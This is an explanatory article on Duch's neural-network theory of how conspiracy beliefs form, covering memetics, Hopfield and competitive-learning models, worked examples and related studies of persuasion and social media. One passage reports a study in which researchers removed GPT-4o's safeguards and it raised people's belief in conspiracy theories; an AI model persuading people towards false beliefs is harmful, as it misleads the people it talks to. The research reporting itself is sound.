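# Włodzisław Duch's "Memetics and neural models of conspiracy theories" (2021)

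## From Dawkins's memes to Duch's preprint, 1976 to early 2021

In September 2021 the journal *Patterns* published "Memetics and neural models of conspiracy theories", in which the Polish researcher Włodzisław Duch proposes that a meme, the supposed unit of culture, is a stable state of the brain's memory network. He argues that conspiracy beliefs can form when a person learns fast under strong emotion and the brain then quickly stops adapting, which fixes any false associations formed during that learning. He illustrates the idea with simulations of simple neural networks, in which distorted memories merge into a few states that draw in unrelated experiences.

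Duch is a professor at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń, Poland, where he works on neural networks, artificial intelligence and cognitive science. He began in quantum chemistry and, according to his own list of talks, was lecturing on neural networks from "a physicist's point of view" by November 1992.

A conspiracy theory explains public events by the secret plots of a powerful group. *Deconstructing the Conspiratorial Mind*, a 2022 paper on the psychology of such theories, also requires that the plot harm the believer's own group or the whole community. Under Ted Goertzel's 1994 definition, which *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation* (2021) adopts, the believer also thinks that someone is hiding the true account of an event, although a more probable explanation is available. The requirement of a more probable explanation matters because some conspiracies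 are real. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) used exposed scandals to estimate how likely a conspiracy is to fail over time. Duch deals only with false theories, such as the beliefs that shape-shifting lizards rule the world or that the moon landing was faked. However, a model of distorted memory cannot determine which beliefs are distorted, because that requires evidence about the events themselves.

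### Memes and the troubles of memetics

The British evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of cultural information that passes between people by imitation, as a gene passes between generations. The idea predates the word, and *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, a survey of memory research, quotes Darwin's contemporary Huxley as saying that a theory has a right to exist for as long as it can resist extinction by its rivals.

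Memetics, the study of how memes spread, borrows the idea of fitness from biology. *Whatever happened to memetics?* (Agner Fog, 2023) explains that a meme's fitness is its ability to spread, whether or not it benefits its carriers. A funny joke, for example, spreads further than a bad one. Whether a claim is true doesn't affect its fitness when people can't easily check it, and sometimes doesn't even when they can. Fog gives Pizzagate, the story that leading US Democrats abused children in the basement of a pizza restaurant, as an example of a conspiracy theory with high fitness. It combines food, sex, danger and the protection of children, the four topics that Richard Brodie, an earlier writer on memes, had identified as the most emotionally powerful.

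A memeplex is a set of memes on one subject that support each other. Someone who believes that NASA staged the moon landing will usually also believe that the photographs are fake and that the astronauts are keeping quiet, and each belief makes the others easier to accept.

Memetics was popular in the 1990s and then lost its appeal to scientists. Its main periodical, the *Journal of Memetics*, stopped publishing in 2005. Fog blames researchers for taking the analogy with genetics too far. They argued at length over how to define the unit of cultural selection, whether it was indivisible, and how to separate the information from its material form. Geneticists built elaborate mathematical models but found no real-world data to fit them. The field also satisfied neither natural scientists, who wanted precise definitions, nor humanities scholars, who distrusted biological explanations of culture.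 Philosophical objections have persisted. In *Teoretyczne trudności memetyki* ("Theoretical difficulties of memetics"), Kowalczyk-Purol (2018) again discusses the comparison with genes and what kind of thing a cultural replicator is.

Fog advises treating the meme as a fuzzy concept, since no single formula fits a shared video, a music genre and a religious cult. Duch instead tries to make the concept more exact. In an interview with Żaneta Kopczyńska, he asked, "But, what is the meme from the physical, neuroscientific point of view?" and said that nobody had described it so far. Her article for the university's news site, *Memetics and neural models of conspiracy theories*, has the same title as his paper. His claim was slightly overstated, because in October 2015 a group at two universities in São Paulo had published *A neurobiologically inspired model of social cognition*, which sets out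 the theory of memes in a formal language suited to neural information processing and applies it to the spread of memes on the internet. Still, most researchers in memetics had not worked on the problem.

A meme is usually understood to be independent of its material, and *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* notes that the same meme could exist in a brain, a book or a computer. If a meme is a state of a neural network, as Duch proposes, a printed slogan is at most a stimulus that can put a reader's brain into that state. It also becomes hard to say when two people have the same meme, since no two brains have the same wiring. In *Multi-level explanations in neuroscience*, a lecture of June 2018, Duch cited some relevant evidence, brain-imaging work from 2008 by Tom Mitchell and colleagues. They found that when different people thought about the same noun, their brain activity was similar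 enough to train one classifier on everybody's data. However, a noun is much simpler than a belief about who runs the world.

### Associative memory and attractors

The physical theory that Duch uses is older than his interest in memes. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a simple network that works as an associative memory. Such a memory can recover a whole stored item from a fragment or a damaged copy, whereas an ordinary computer finds the item by its address.

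The network consists of units that can each be in one of two states, +1 or −1. They correspond roughly to neurons that are active or silent. Write s_i for the state of unit i, and w_ij for the strength of the connection between units i and j, which stands for a synapse. To store a pattern, one strengthens the connection between every two units that have the same state in the pattern, and makes it negative between units that differ. This is a form of Hebb's rule, often put as "cells that fire together wire together". Every overall state of the network then has an energy:

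E = −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j

The sum runs over all i and j, so it counts each pair of units twice, and the factor ½ corrects for this. A pair lowers the energy when its two states fit the connection between them and raises it when they do not. Low energy therefore means the current state agrees well with what the network has learned.

Recall updates one unit at a time. A unit adds up the weighted input from all the others, h_i = Σ w_ij s_j, and flips only if the total has the opposite sign to its current state, s_i. The flip changes the energy by 2 s_i h_i (with s_i the old state), which is negative, so every flip lowers the energy. Since the network has finitely many states, it must come to rest in a local minimum, a state whose energy no single flip can lower. *In-Context Exemplars as Clues to Retrieving from Large Associative Memory* (2023) describes the result as the return of the stored pattern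 most similar to the query, which is usually what happens when the network holds few patterns.

A network of five units illustrates this. Suppose it stores the single pattern (+1, +1, −1, +1, −1), with connections of strength +1 between units that agree and −1 between units that differ. The energy of this pattern is −10. If the third unit is flipped, the network starts from (+1, +1, +1, +1, −1), with an energy of −2. The other four units send the third a total input of −4, so it flips back to −1, which restores the stored pattern and lowers the energy to −10.

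The network still recovers the pattern when two units are damaged, but with three damaged it settles into the mirror image, (−1, −1, +1, −1, +1), which also has an energy of −10 although nobody stored it. Both end states are attractors, states towards which activity settles from many starting points. The starting points that lead to an attractor form its basin of attraction, and in this network each basin contains 16 of the 32 possible states.

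A common picture is a landscape in which a ball rolls to the bottom of whichever valley it starts in. In Duch's theory, the landscape is a person's memory, the ball is the brain's current activity, and a meme is the bottom of a valley. A valley that becomes very wide will catch experiences that have little to do with what first formed it.

The analogy is limited because the proof that the energy never rises requires connections of equal strength in both directions, which synapses in a brain generally lack. Brain activity also never settles permanently, so Duch defines a meme as a quasi-stable attractor, a state that holds for some time before activity moves on.

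### Distorted beliefs as memory dynamics

Psychiatrists used this kind of model long before Duch. In 1987 Ralph Hoffman, a psychiatrist at Yale, tried to explain schizophrenic and manic disorders with a Hopfield network. *A Review on Neural Network Models of Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2019) calls this the earliest neural network model of schizophrenia. As Hoffman stored more patterns in the network, it began to settle into "parasitic" attractors that matched none of the stored memories. He suggested that an overloaded memory might produce disordered thought in a similar way. The review points out that he had no biological evidence for this and relied on a similarity between the network's behaviour and that of patients. Even so, a later model built on his work.

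Hoffman's work shows that a memory network can produce false states without any false input. It explains less about why a particular false belief is so hard to give up. The psychologists O'Connor and Gabora (2009) address that question in *Applying Complexity Theory to a Dynamical Process Model*, which they posted on the preprint server arXiv only in September 2013. They describe a person's worldview as a web of understandings that organizes and renews itself, because one thought sets off another and each new impression gets its meaning from what is already there. This lets people plan and draw analogies, but a person whose worldview is slightly biased will also interpret the next impression in a biased way, which makes the worldview more biased.

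Panic disorder is one of O'Connor and Gabora's clearest cases. A person notices a racing heart and takes it for a heart attack. The resulting fear makes the heart beat faster, which seems to confirm the interpretation. In anorexia, the conviction of being fat can grow stronger as the person loses weight. O'Connor and Gabora think the same basic process occurs in disorders with very different beliefs, and they offer this as a tentative model. They do not claim that thinking is always the first cause, and they allow for emotional and biological influences.

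O'Connor and Gabora's cases are mostly patients' beliefs about themselves. Conspiracy theories are beliefs about public events, and half of Americans accept at least one, according to a 2014 survey study that *Investigating Memorization of Conspiracy Theories in Text Generation* cites. One should therefore be careful about applying a model of illness to them. The process O'Connor and Gabora describe is also largely gradual self-confirmation. Duch said in his 2018 lecture that deep beliefs can form slowly or rapidly, but he presented only the rapid case. His proposal is best read as an addition to accounts like theirs, since it is mainly about how the distortion arises.

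### The road to print

Kopczyńska writes that Duch produced his first report on memes, attractors and conspiracy theories ten years before the article in *Patterns*, which would be about 2011. His list of talks shows none on memes or conspiracy theories in 2011 or 2012. In May 2013 he spoke on "Memy w mózgach" ("Memes in brains") at a student conference in Toruń, and in March 2014 on "Dlaczego wierzymy w teorie spiskowe?" ("Why do we believe in conspiracy theories?") at a conference in Kraków on brain, mind and religion.

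The paper became public on arXiv in August 2015. Its identifying number is among that month's entries in *Neurons and Cognition* (2015), the server's listing for that field. Authors can post work on arXiv before any journal has reviewed it and later replace it with a new version under the same number. The work is therefore about six years older than the journal article's date suggests, and Duch had put it forward well before the COVID-19 pandemic, which by 2021 had become the usual setting for discussions of conspiracy theories.

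Journals turned the paper down. Duch told Kopczyńska that he had suggested ten possible reviewers and that "nobody felt competent enough to review it". He thought the concept had seemed too innovative. Neuroscientists, he said, prefer experiments on rats, and people who build computer models do not deal with the subtle phenomena of memetics. *A recipe for a conspiracy theory memes and neuroscience*, in Research in Poland, gives a similar account, but it draws on Kopczyńska's article and so is not independent confirmation. Neither article names the journals or quotes an editor. The paper was plausibly hard to place because it spanned three fields. Editors may also have hesitated over a theory of human belief that came with simulations but no measurements on people. Fog makes a similar complaint about the early models in memetics.

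Duch had the main idea in place by the summer of 2018. He gave his lecture that June at a school of theoretical physics in Zakopane, and its closing slides describe emotional arousal followed by fast learning, then a fall in plasticity (the readiness of the brain's connections to change) that leaves "frozen" pathways. The slides also mention "sinks" that attract many unrelated episodes and a mind changed into a "memplex", and they cite the preprint by its title and number. They do not yet use "rapid freezing of high neuroplasticity", Duch's name for the mechanism in 2021.

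One step in the argument also changed. In the lecture, traumatic experience and hopelessness lower the brain's plasticity, but in the interview with Kopczyńska, an explanation that suddenly appears after a trauma can lower it. In the interview's account, the conspiracy theory itself helps stop the learning, and the two accounts would need different tests. A later version of the preprint is dated 17 January 2021, about eight months before the paper came out in *Patterns*.

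## The 2021 model: fast learning, then a sudden stop

Rapid freezing of high neuroplasticity (RFHN) starts with an important event that nobody can yet explain. Suppose a factory explodes in a small town, and the frightened residents hear contradictory reports. Strong emotion releases neurotransmitters that temporarily make the brain more plastic, so it learns quickly. This is usually helpful because people need to remember dangerous events. But as Duch noted in his 2018 lecture, fast learning also makes wrong interpretations more likely. The residents store rumours together with facts and associate both with their fear. Research in Poland's *A recipe for a conspiracy theory* adds that people in this state selectively memorize information that matches their first impression.

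Then someone says that the owners blew up the factory for the insurance money. Duch told Kopczyńska that simple explanations are attractive because they save the brain energy and give a pleasant sense of understanding, and that even a false explanation is "always better than no explanation at all". The brain's plasticity now drops sharply, and the associations formed in the first few days stay in place. When a water main bursts a year later, the news activates the same memories, and some residents suspect the owners again.

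It is unclear what makes plasticity drop. Duch has named two causes, hopelessness and the sudden explanation itself, and Research in Poland suggests a third, information overload. Overload is probably greatest while reports are still coming in, whereas hopelessness could take weeks to develop.

### The competitive learning rule

Duch's simulations use competitive learning. A competitive network consists of nodes, and each node has a list of numbers, its weights, that stands for a stored pattern. An input is a list of the same length, so one can picture nodes and inputs as points in the same space. When an input x arrives, the nearest node wins. The network then moves the winner, and often other nodes too, towards the input:

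Δw_i = ε(t) h_i(t) (x − w_i)

Here w_i is the position of node i, and x − w_i is the step that would take it all the way to the input. The factor ε(t), between 0 and 1, represents neuroplasticity in the model and sets the fraction of that step the node takes at time t. The node covers half the distance when ε = 0.5 and a hundredth of it when ε = 0.01.

The factor h_i(t) determines how far the other nodes move along with the winner. It is 1 for the winner and usually smaller for the rest. In a self-organizing map, a common type of competitive network, the nodes have fixed places on a grid, and h_i falls with distance from the winner on that grid. Neural gas, another type, has no grid. It ranks all nodes by distance from the input, with rank k = 0 for the winner, and sets h_i = e^(−k/λ). Almost all nodes move together when λ is large, and only the winner moves much when λ is small.

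Programmers normally start training with a large ε and a wide neighbourhood, which roughly arranges the nodes. They then reduce both slowly so that each node settles in its own part of the data. RFHN also starts with large values and ends with small ones, but it skips almost all of the slow reduction between them.

Several steps of RFHN have obvious counterparts in such a network. A large ε represents emotional arousal, a sudden cut in ε represents the freezing, and the inputs represent experiences. Assigning a later input to the nearest node represents a new event activating an old memory.

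The rule has no separate term for the explanation, which could be one more input or whatever causes the cut in ε. It also has no counterpart to selective memory, because it moves nodes towards every input, whether or not that input agrees with earlier ones. A simple explanation has no advantage in the network, which has no energy budget. The simulations can therefore represent the rise and fall of plasticity, but the rule leaves out much of what makes RFHN a theory about explanations.

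### A worked example with three nodes

In an illustrative example that does not come from Duch, three nodes sit at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on a line from 0 to 1. The boundary between two neighbouring nodes lies halfway between them, so the first node captures all inputs below 0.35, the second those from 0.35 to 0.65, and the third the rest.

Now three inputs arrive at 0.9, with ε = 0.5 and h = 1 for every node. Each input halves every node's distance from 0.9, so an eighth of the distance remains after all three. The nodes end up at 0.8125, 0.85 and 0.8875. Every input below 0.831, or 83% of the line, now activates the first node. The network used to match an input at 0.1 with a memory at 0.2, but now matches it with one at 0.8125.

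Suppose ε then falls to 0.01 and only the winner moves. If all further inputs arrive at 0.1, the first node wins each time, but its distance from 0.1 shrinks by only 1% per input. It takes 196 such inputs to bring the node below 0.2, compared with three if ε had stayed at 0.5.

The sudden drop in plasticity preserves the effect of a particular moment. If ε had stayed at 0.5, with h = 1, three inputs at 0.1 would have pulled all the nodes down to just below 0.2. The network would then have followed the latest news, with no lasting distortion.

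The neighbourhood is just as important. If only the winner had moved from the start, the three inputs at 0.9 would have shifted the third node from 0.8 to 0.8875 without moving the others, and the first node's boundary would still be at 0.35. A large ε therefore causes the collapse only if many nodes move together. Duch's account of arousal gives a reason for faster learning, but a biological reading of the model also has to explain why one frightening event should change many unrelated memories at once. One possible reason is that neurotransmitters such as dopamine act on large parts of the brain, although this would better explain a general readiness to learn than a general movement towards one event.

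The inputs determine where the nodes gather but hardly affect the merging. When every node moves halfway towards the same point, the gaps between nodes halve, wherever that point is. Three inputs at 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5 would have shrunk the gaps from 0.3 to 0.0375, just as three inputs at 0.9 did.

### What Duch simulated

In the 2018 lecture, Duch outlined an early version of the model. Its inputs are concept vectors, which are lists of numbers derived from a large collection of texts. Words with similar uses get similar numbers. The model then maps the concepts with either multidimensional scaling, which preserves the distances between points as well as it can, or growing neural gas, a competitive network that adds nodes as it learns.

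The lecture describes how a conspiracy belief develops in four stages. At first, remembered episodes serve as reference points, and they reflect reality if the person's observations are unbiased. Next comes "extreme plasticity", which causes severe distortions and false associations when a depressed mood follows it. In the third stage, the person's view of the world has "big holes", which simple explanations fill. In the worked example, the hole is the stretch from 0 to 0.81, which has no nodes left. Duch labels the last stage "memoids" and describes such people as "ready for sacrifice". A map of concepts might show the holes, but it can't show a person's willingness to make sacrifices for a belief.

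The slides cite a 1991 paper by Martinetz and Schulten for growing neural gas, but they introduced neural gas, and Bernd Fritzke later developed the growing version. The difference matters for RFHN because ε normally declines in neural gas on a schedule the programmer sets in advance, whereas it stays constant in growing neural gas unless the programmer imposes a drop. In both networks the programmer decides when plasticity falls, so the simulation cannot show whether hopelessness, overload or a sudden explanation would make it fall in a brain.

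In the 2021 paper, Duch used both stationary data, whose distribution stays the same, and non-stationary data, whose distribution changes during training. Non-stationary data are closer to the factory story, where the news in the first week differs from the news over the following year. They also make an early freeze more harmful, because the nodes can no longer adjust to the change. But the worked example suggests that merging does not depend on changing data, since wide, fast learning draws the nodes together whatever the inputs.

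Duch told Kopczyńska that the states become so condensed "that practically everything merges into one place". Many attractor states together form what he calls a sink. This agrees with a change in the paper's abstract. The preprint's abstract describes memes with large basins of attraction, which suggests a single dominant meme. In the published abstract, Duch instead describes many states with overlapping basins and presents RFHN as "one plausible mechanism". The new wording suggests many nearly identical memes, which is also what the worked example produces.

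The later wording has its own problem, because strictly speaking, basins of attraction cannot overlap. In a network without randomness, each starting point leads to only one end state. The regions of a competitive network cannot overlap either. The phrase does make sense if the network is noisy. In the worked example, an input at 0.1 is 0.7125 from the first node, 0.75 from the second and 0.7875 from the third. These distances are so similar that a small disturbance could change which node wins. The change would hardly matter, since all three nodes now represent almost the same memory.

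### Regions and basins

A more serious objection is that a competitive network of this kind has no basins of attraction. A node's region is a nearest-neighbour cell, the set of inputs closer to that node than to any other. The network compares distances, picks the closest node and stops. A recurrent network such as Hopfield's has basins because its units keep influencing each other until their activity settles. Nearest-neighbour cells are easy to draw, but *Breeding novel solutions in the brain*, which models thinking with recurrent networks, describes the structure of a basin as hard to assess, "let alone visualize". Duch's simulations are therefore relevant to memes only if each node adequately represents an attractor and each cell its basin.

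The substitution affects the result because a standard competitive network assigns every input to a node, whereas a person may hear something that resembles nothing they know. The nodes' cells always fill the whole space, so if all the nodes crowd into one corner, some node has to capture everything else. This rule partly explains the large region in the worked example.

Unexpectedly, the node that captures 83% of the line stays furthest from the emotional event at 0.9. The third node ends closest to the event but captures only the inputs above 0.869, or 13% of the line. If the nodes are memes, the one that attracts most unrelated experiences is therefore the one that least resembles the frightening event. This is a minor problem if the whole cluster counts as one sink, but a major one if each node is a separate meme.

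The model also conflicts with Duch's account of how these beliefs grow stronger. He told Kopczyńska that each activation of a memory reinforces it, so that more and more observations fall into its basin. But under the competitive rule, a node moves towards each unrelated input it captures, which slightly repairs the distortion. If the later inputs in the worked example were spread evenly over the line, the first node would drift towards the middle of its large region, its boundary would move down, and the second node would begin to win more inputs. With enough of these inputs, the nodes would spread out again, to about 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. The distortion would be permanent only if ε fell to zero or the person kept meeting the same kind of information.

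The rule is not specific to conspiracies. The inputs at 0.9 could stand for a secret plot, a dog bite or the first days of a love affair, and they could be entirely accurate. If the owners really had blown up the factory, residents who learned this under strong emotion would experience the same merging and might wrongly blame the owners for the water main too. RFHN could therefore explain why someone connects unrelated events, but not why the connection so often involves a hidden group with a plan.

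The model also can't explain by itself why some residents come to believe the theory and others do not. In the interview, Duch attributes part of the variation between people to genes involved in dopamine signalling, such as COMT and DRD2, and part to upbringing and experience. A competitive network could represent these differences as different values of ε and different starting positions. But without measurements of either, one could fit the model to almost any pattern of belief.

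Duch claims less for the simulations than these objections might suggest. According to Kopczyńska, he says they should draw attention to the kinds of distortion common in neural networks, and that simple models can illustrate the processes he presumes. He accepts that only more complex models could make predictions comparable with results from brain imaging or behavioural experiments. He does not plan experiments on people in the near future, partly because deliberately confusing them would be unethical and partly because current techniques can hardly detect such subtle changes. The model works as an illustration because it shows that a short period of fast learning followed by a freeze can distort a memory system even when the later inputs are not faulty, but it is not evidence that this happens in people who believe conspiracy theories.

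### Merged memories in networks with true attractors

The objection about basins would matter less if recurrent networks behaved the same way. In *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025) tracked the attractors of such a network as it learned. It had 81 neurons and started with almost no connections. They showed it six random patterns in turn, each for 12 time units, and repeated the series for 6,000 time units while the connections changed by a form of Hebb's rule. To find out what the network had stored at a given stage, they froze the connections, removed the input and examined where activity settled.

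Essex and colleagues found that attractors and their basins appear and disappear through bifurcations, sudden changes in a system's behaviour when a gradually changing quantity passes a critical value. These bifurcations caused abrupt forgetting whether the network kept training on one set of patterns or switched to another. They also identified a possible origin of spurious memories like the parasitic attractors in Hoffman's network. True attractors can therefore change suddenly even when learning is slow and steady, so an abruptly formed belief need not result from an abrupt change in plasticity.

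The study does not test RFHN, because the learning rate was constant and low. The connections adapted over about 300 time units, so one presentation of a pattern moved them only about 4% of the way towards fitting it. But the study's method would suit such a test well if one raised the learning rate, froze the connections after a short time and measured the basins.

*Diverse perceptual biases emerge from Hebbian plasticity in a recurrent neural network* describes another recurrent model, in which memories do merge. The network receives stimuli of varying intensity and keeps learning throughout. After a few trials it develops an attractor and represents the same intensity after each stimulus ends. The paper also cites a proof by Blumenfeld and colleagues that a single attractor emerges when a network learns, in one step, a series of patterns that gradually change into one another. Memories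 merge in these models without a sudden drop in plasticity, and the patterns that merge are related, whereas Duch's sinks attract unrelated ones.

A calculation with a simple Hopfield network, again only an illustration, shows why this difference matters. Suppose that a large network of +1 and −1 units stores one old pattern and then receives a new, emotional pattern three times with ε = 0.5. Each time, every connection moves halfway to the value that the new pattern requires, so the final connections are one eighth old pattern and seven eighths new. The old pattern remains stable only if the two patterns agree in about 43% to 57% of the units. Outside that range, it stops being an attractor. Activity that starts at the old pattern then ends in the new one if agreement is higher, or in the new pattern's mirror image if agreement is lower.

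Two unrelated patterns agree in about half of their units, so after three presentations an unrelated memory will usually survive in a large network, while the new memory absorbs a similar one. After five presentations the safe range of agreement shrinks to between about 48% and 52%, and a network of moderate size would lose many unrelated memories too. Fast learning followed by a freeze can therefore produce a sink with true attractors, but the sink absorbs related memories first. The residents of the factory town would reinterpret earlier accidents at the plant well before they began to suspect the owners over a water main.

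A recurrent network also fits Duch's account of reinforcement better than a competitive one does. When an unrelated experience falls into the new pattern's basin, activity settles in that pattern. If the network is still learning, Hebb's rule then strengthens the connections that support the pattern, so each activation makes the memory stronger.

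## What the model implies for persuasion, misinformation and digital media

In his interview with Kopczyńska, Duch discusses who is likely to believe a conspiracy theory and why argument so rarely helps. The simulations did not test these claims, so the evidence for them has to come from elsewhere.

### Who is likely to believe

"We think the way our brains allow us to do," Duch told Kopczyńska. He attributes this partly to three dopamine-related genes: COMT, which codes for an enzyme that breaks dopamine down; DRD2, which codes for a dopamine receptor; and DARPP-32, which codes for a protein that relays dopamine's signal inside cells. In his view, such genes affect personality and predispositions but don't determine particular decisions. Experience, starting in the womb, also leaves some neurons easy to activate and others that need strong stimulation.

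Some evidence supports the genetic part. In *Dopaminergic genes predict individual differences in susceptibility to confirmation bias*, participants who received instructions about a learning task relied too much on them and too little on their own experience of the task. A variant of the COMT gene predicted how far they kept following the instructions as contrary evidence built up. Variants of DARPP-32 and DRD2 predicted how they learned from good and bad outcomes.

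However, trusting a wrong instruction in a laboratory is very different from believing that NASA faked the moon landing. In a 2020 dissertation, *Dopaminergic Genes Predictive of Unmotivated Confirmation Bias are not Predictive of Motivated Confirmation Bias*, the same three genes did not predict motivated bias, which often occurs when a belief is part of a person's individual or group identity. Many conspiracy beliefs are tied to identity, so the genes may matter least for the believers who are Duch's main interest.

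Psychologists have also linked conspiracy belief to personality. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) lists sub-clinical psychopathy and a form of schizotypy, a trait that involves jumping to conclusions and discounting contrary evidence. Jumping to conclusions resembles the way the brain stops learning too early in RFHN, but it is a lasting habit, whereas the early stop in RFHN follows a particular upsetting event.

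Duch also argues that simple explanations save effort, but people often perceive conspiracy claims as more complex than ordinary explanations, as Cheng, Quelle and Hale (2026) point out in *Language Mutations Sustain the Persistences of Conspiracy Theories on Social Media*. "They planned the pandemic" is a short sentence, but for it to be true, thousands of people would have to keep a secret. Duch's point holds only if "simple" means easy to take in, regardless of how much else has to be true.

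### Why the beliefs last

Duch describes how recalling a false memory reinforces it. Kopczyńska adds in her article that this is a physical process that "cannot be changed by simple persuasion", because rewiring the brain takes a lot of energy. She does not present the sentence as a direct quotation, so the exact wording may be hers.

The argument is weak as it stands, because all learning physically changes the brain. This includes forming the false belief in the first place and learning that a shop has moved, which most people accept after hearing it once. The need for physical change therefore can't explain why a belief resists correction, but low plasticity or a very wide basin of attraction could.

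Low plasticity slows persuasion but doesn't prevent it. In the earlier three-node example, with ε frozen at 0.01, three contrary inputs move the winning node about 3% of the way towards them, and moving it 20% takes 23 inputs.

### The chatbot experiment

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, responding to the evidence each person had given. A control group talked with the same model about an unrelated subject. The conversations reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. It also appeared in people whose beliefs were deeply entrenched.

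Later experiments suggest that the effect depends more on facts than on any special trust in machines. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2025 that it largely disappeared when the model had to argue without facts and evidence. Esther Boissin and colleagues found in the same year that the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

These results refute the strong claim that argument cannot change such beliefs. Duch could reply that a conversation tailored to one person's evidence is not "simple" persuasion, but then he would need to say in advance what counts as simple. The results do not refute RFHN, which is mainly a theory of how the beliefs form. Average belief also fell by only 20%, as one would expect if plasticity were low but not zero. That drop requires an ε of about 0.07 if each round counts as a single input, or about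 0.01 if the three rounds contained 23 separate arguments. Because neither ε nor the number of inputs is fixed, almost any partial reduction could fit the model.

The two-month follow-up is more informative, because the belief had not grown back. A network with low plasticity should preserve the reduction, just as it preserved the original belief. But if each recall strengthens the false memory, the remaining belief should have grown whenever participants thought about it. The result therefore counts against strong reinforcement, unless participants rarely thought about the theory.

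The conversations also slightly reduced belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed. A shared sink could explain this, since weakening it would affect everything that falls into it. A simpler change could also explain it, such as participants becoming more careful about evidence in general.

The reverse experiment is a problem for RFHN as a general account. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with participants who were unsure about them. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief when arguing for a theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against one. The participants had not just lived through a disaster, so people can evidently move towards a conspiracy theory during an ordinary conversation, without the shock that starts the process in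 RFHN.

### Digital media and information overload

Researchers in Poland blame the digital revolution and an "epidemic" of fake news for the spread of conspiracy theories, and they credit Duch's paper with the idea that overload is a cause of the freeze. Both ideas are plausible, but they are assertions, not results of the simulations. The model contains a single brain, with no other people and no news feed. The brain receives whatever data the programmer supplies, and it cannot choose what to read or pass anything on. This is a large omission in a theory of memes, which by definition spread between people.

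The role of overload is also unclear. In the three-node example, every input before the freeze brings the nodes closer together, so more information means more merging. But if overload causes the freeze, it also prevents further merging. If a brain froze after a fixed number of reports, for example, a faster news feed would bring the freeze forward but leave the distortion the same size. The model has no rule for when overload begins, which Duch would need to show that digital media make the distortion worse.

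The supply of misleading material is easier to document than its effect on belief. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* identified 11 entries in its dataset in which AI-generated content contributed to conspiracy theories, and some of this content had millions of views. View counts do not measure what viewers believed afterwards. Finding that out requires following the same people over time.

### From one theory to the next

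Tschofenig, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026), in *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions*, came closer to doing so. They analysed 7.6 million tweets by 7,416 users of X, then called Twitter, from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The users came from two hashtags, #coronahoax and #virushoax, so they do not represent the public. Language models trained on hand-labelled examples separated tweets that endorsed any of 15 conspiracy theories from tweets that only mentioned or mocked them. The researchers counted a user as having adopted a theory from the user's first tweet endorsing it.

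Immediately after adopting their first theory, users adopted another at nearly 20 times the rate of those who had adopted none. The rate took about 17 days to return to that baseline after a first adoption and about 38 days after a seventh. The analysis controlled for how many of a user's contacts had recently shared each theory, so recent exposure through contacts does not fully explain the rise.

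The next theory a user adopted was usually related to an earlier one. Tschofenig and colleagues grouped the theories into six regions by the similarity of the tweets that endorsed them. Users adopted theories from a new region at roughly half the rate of theories from one they had already entered. Once they had entered a new region, they quickly adopted more theories there, which the researchers call the settler effect.

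To explain the pattern, Tschofenig and colleagues compared three simple models. In one, adoption changes nothing. In another, it temporarily makes the user more open to every conspiracy theory, which cannot explain why related theories come next. The third reproduced the whole pattern. It represents a user's beliefs as a point θ and a theory as a point σ in the same space, and each adoption moves the user part of the way towards the theory:

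θ_new = θ + α(σ − θ)

This has the same form as Duch's learning rule, with α in place of ε(t)h_i(t). His model of a single brain could therefore explain why adopting one theory makes related ones easier to accept. The data fit less well with his broader claim about sinks, because he expects sinks to attract unrelated material too. They fit better with the earlier Hopfield calculation, in which a new memory absorbs similar ones first.

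In the model of Tschofenig and colleagues, beliefs afterwards drift back towards their starting point, whereas in RFHN they stay where the freeze left them. The return of the adoption rate to its baseline seems to favour drift, but it could also happen because the most susceptible users adopt a second theory quickly and leave the waiting group. The average rate among those who remain would then fall even if no individual's susceptibility changed. The tweets also record public endorsement, and a user can stop endorsing new theories without giving up the old ones.

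Duch's model describes a single brain, so it cannot explain the influence of other people. The effect of additional contacts sharing a theory soon levelled off for a user's first adoption but kept growing for later ones, when users with four or more such contacts adopted the theory at almost twice the rate of users with one. The model also does not explain why the most common starting point, the theory that mainstream media deliberately deceive the public, did relatively little to speed up the next adoption. Fewer users started with theories about Bill Gates, but they adopted a second theory sooner.

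If adopting one conspiracy theory makes people more susceptible to others, preventing the first adoption should be especially valuable. Tschofenig and colleagues simulated this on a network of 4,516 users. Warnings that stopped half of all adoptions reduced the spread by about 73%, compared with 69% for locking users out of posting for a week after each adoption. Hiding 95% of conspiracy posts from other users reduced it by 82%. The comparison is biased towards warnings because the simulation makes anyone who heeds one permanently immune to that theory, whereas real users could endorse it a week later.

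### How rewording keeps a claim alive

Cheng, Quelle and Hale studied the claims instead of the users. They collected 446,829 English-language conspiracy posts about COVID-19 from January 2020 to November 2022 and used software to group posts with nearly the same meaning into claims. They counted a claim as dead after 30 days without a new post. Among claims that survived their first day, those whose meaning drifted during that day lasted 27% longer than those that spread without drift. The analysis controlled for early posts, likes, retweets and the number of users involved.

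Changes in the parts of the story were associated with larger differences in how long claims lasted. After accounting for changes of actor and target, Cheng and colleagues found that claims in which the action changed, for example from assigning blame to causing harm, lasted 68% longer. The figures were 46% for a change of actor and 40% for a change of target. These results need more caution than the 27% figure, because a claim that lasts longer has more time to change.

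Cheng and colleagues also read samples of the posts and found that users commonly simplified claims, often to a label such as "hoax" or a call to wake up, and altered them to fit their own opinions. In one case, a post about what other people "proclaim" was followed by one that called the matter the "biggest hoax in history" and added a claim about a plan to depopulate the world.

An associative memory could produce both kinds of change because it settles into stored states. A person who reads a post and repeats it from memory will tend to repeat what they already believed, and details that match nothing in memory will drop out. Cheng and colleagues cite associative memory as a reason people bend messages towards their existing opinions.

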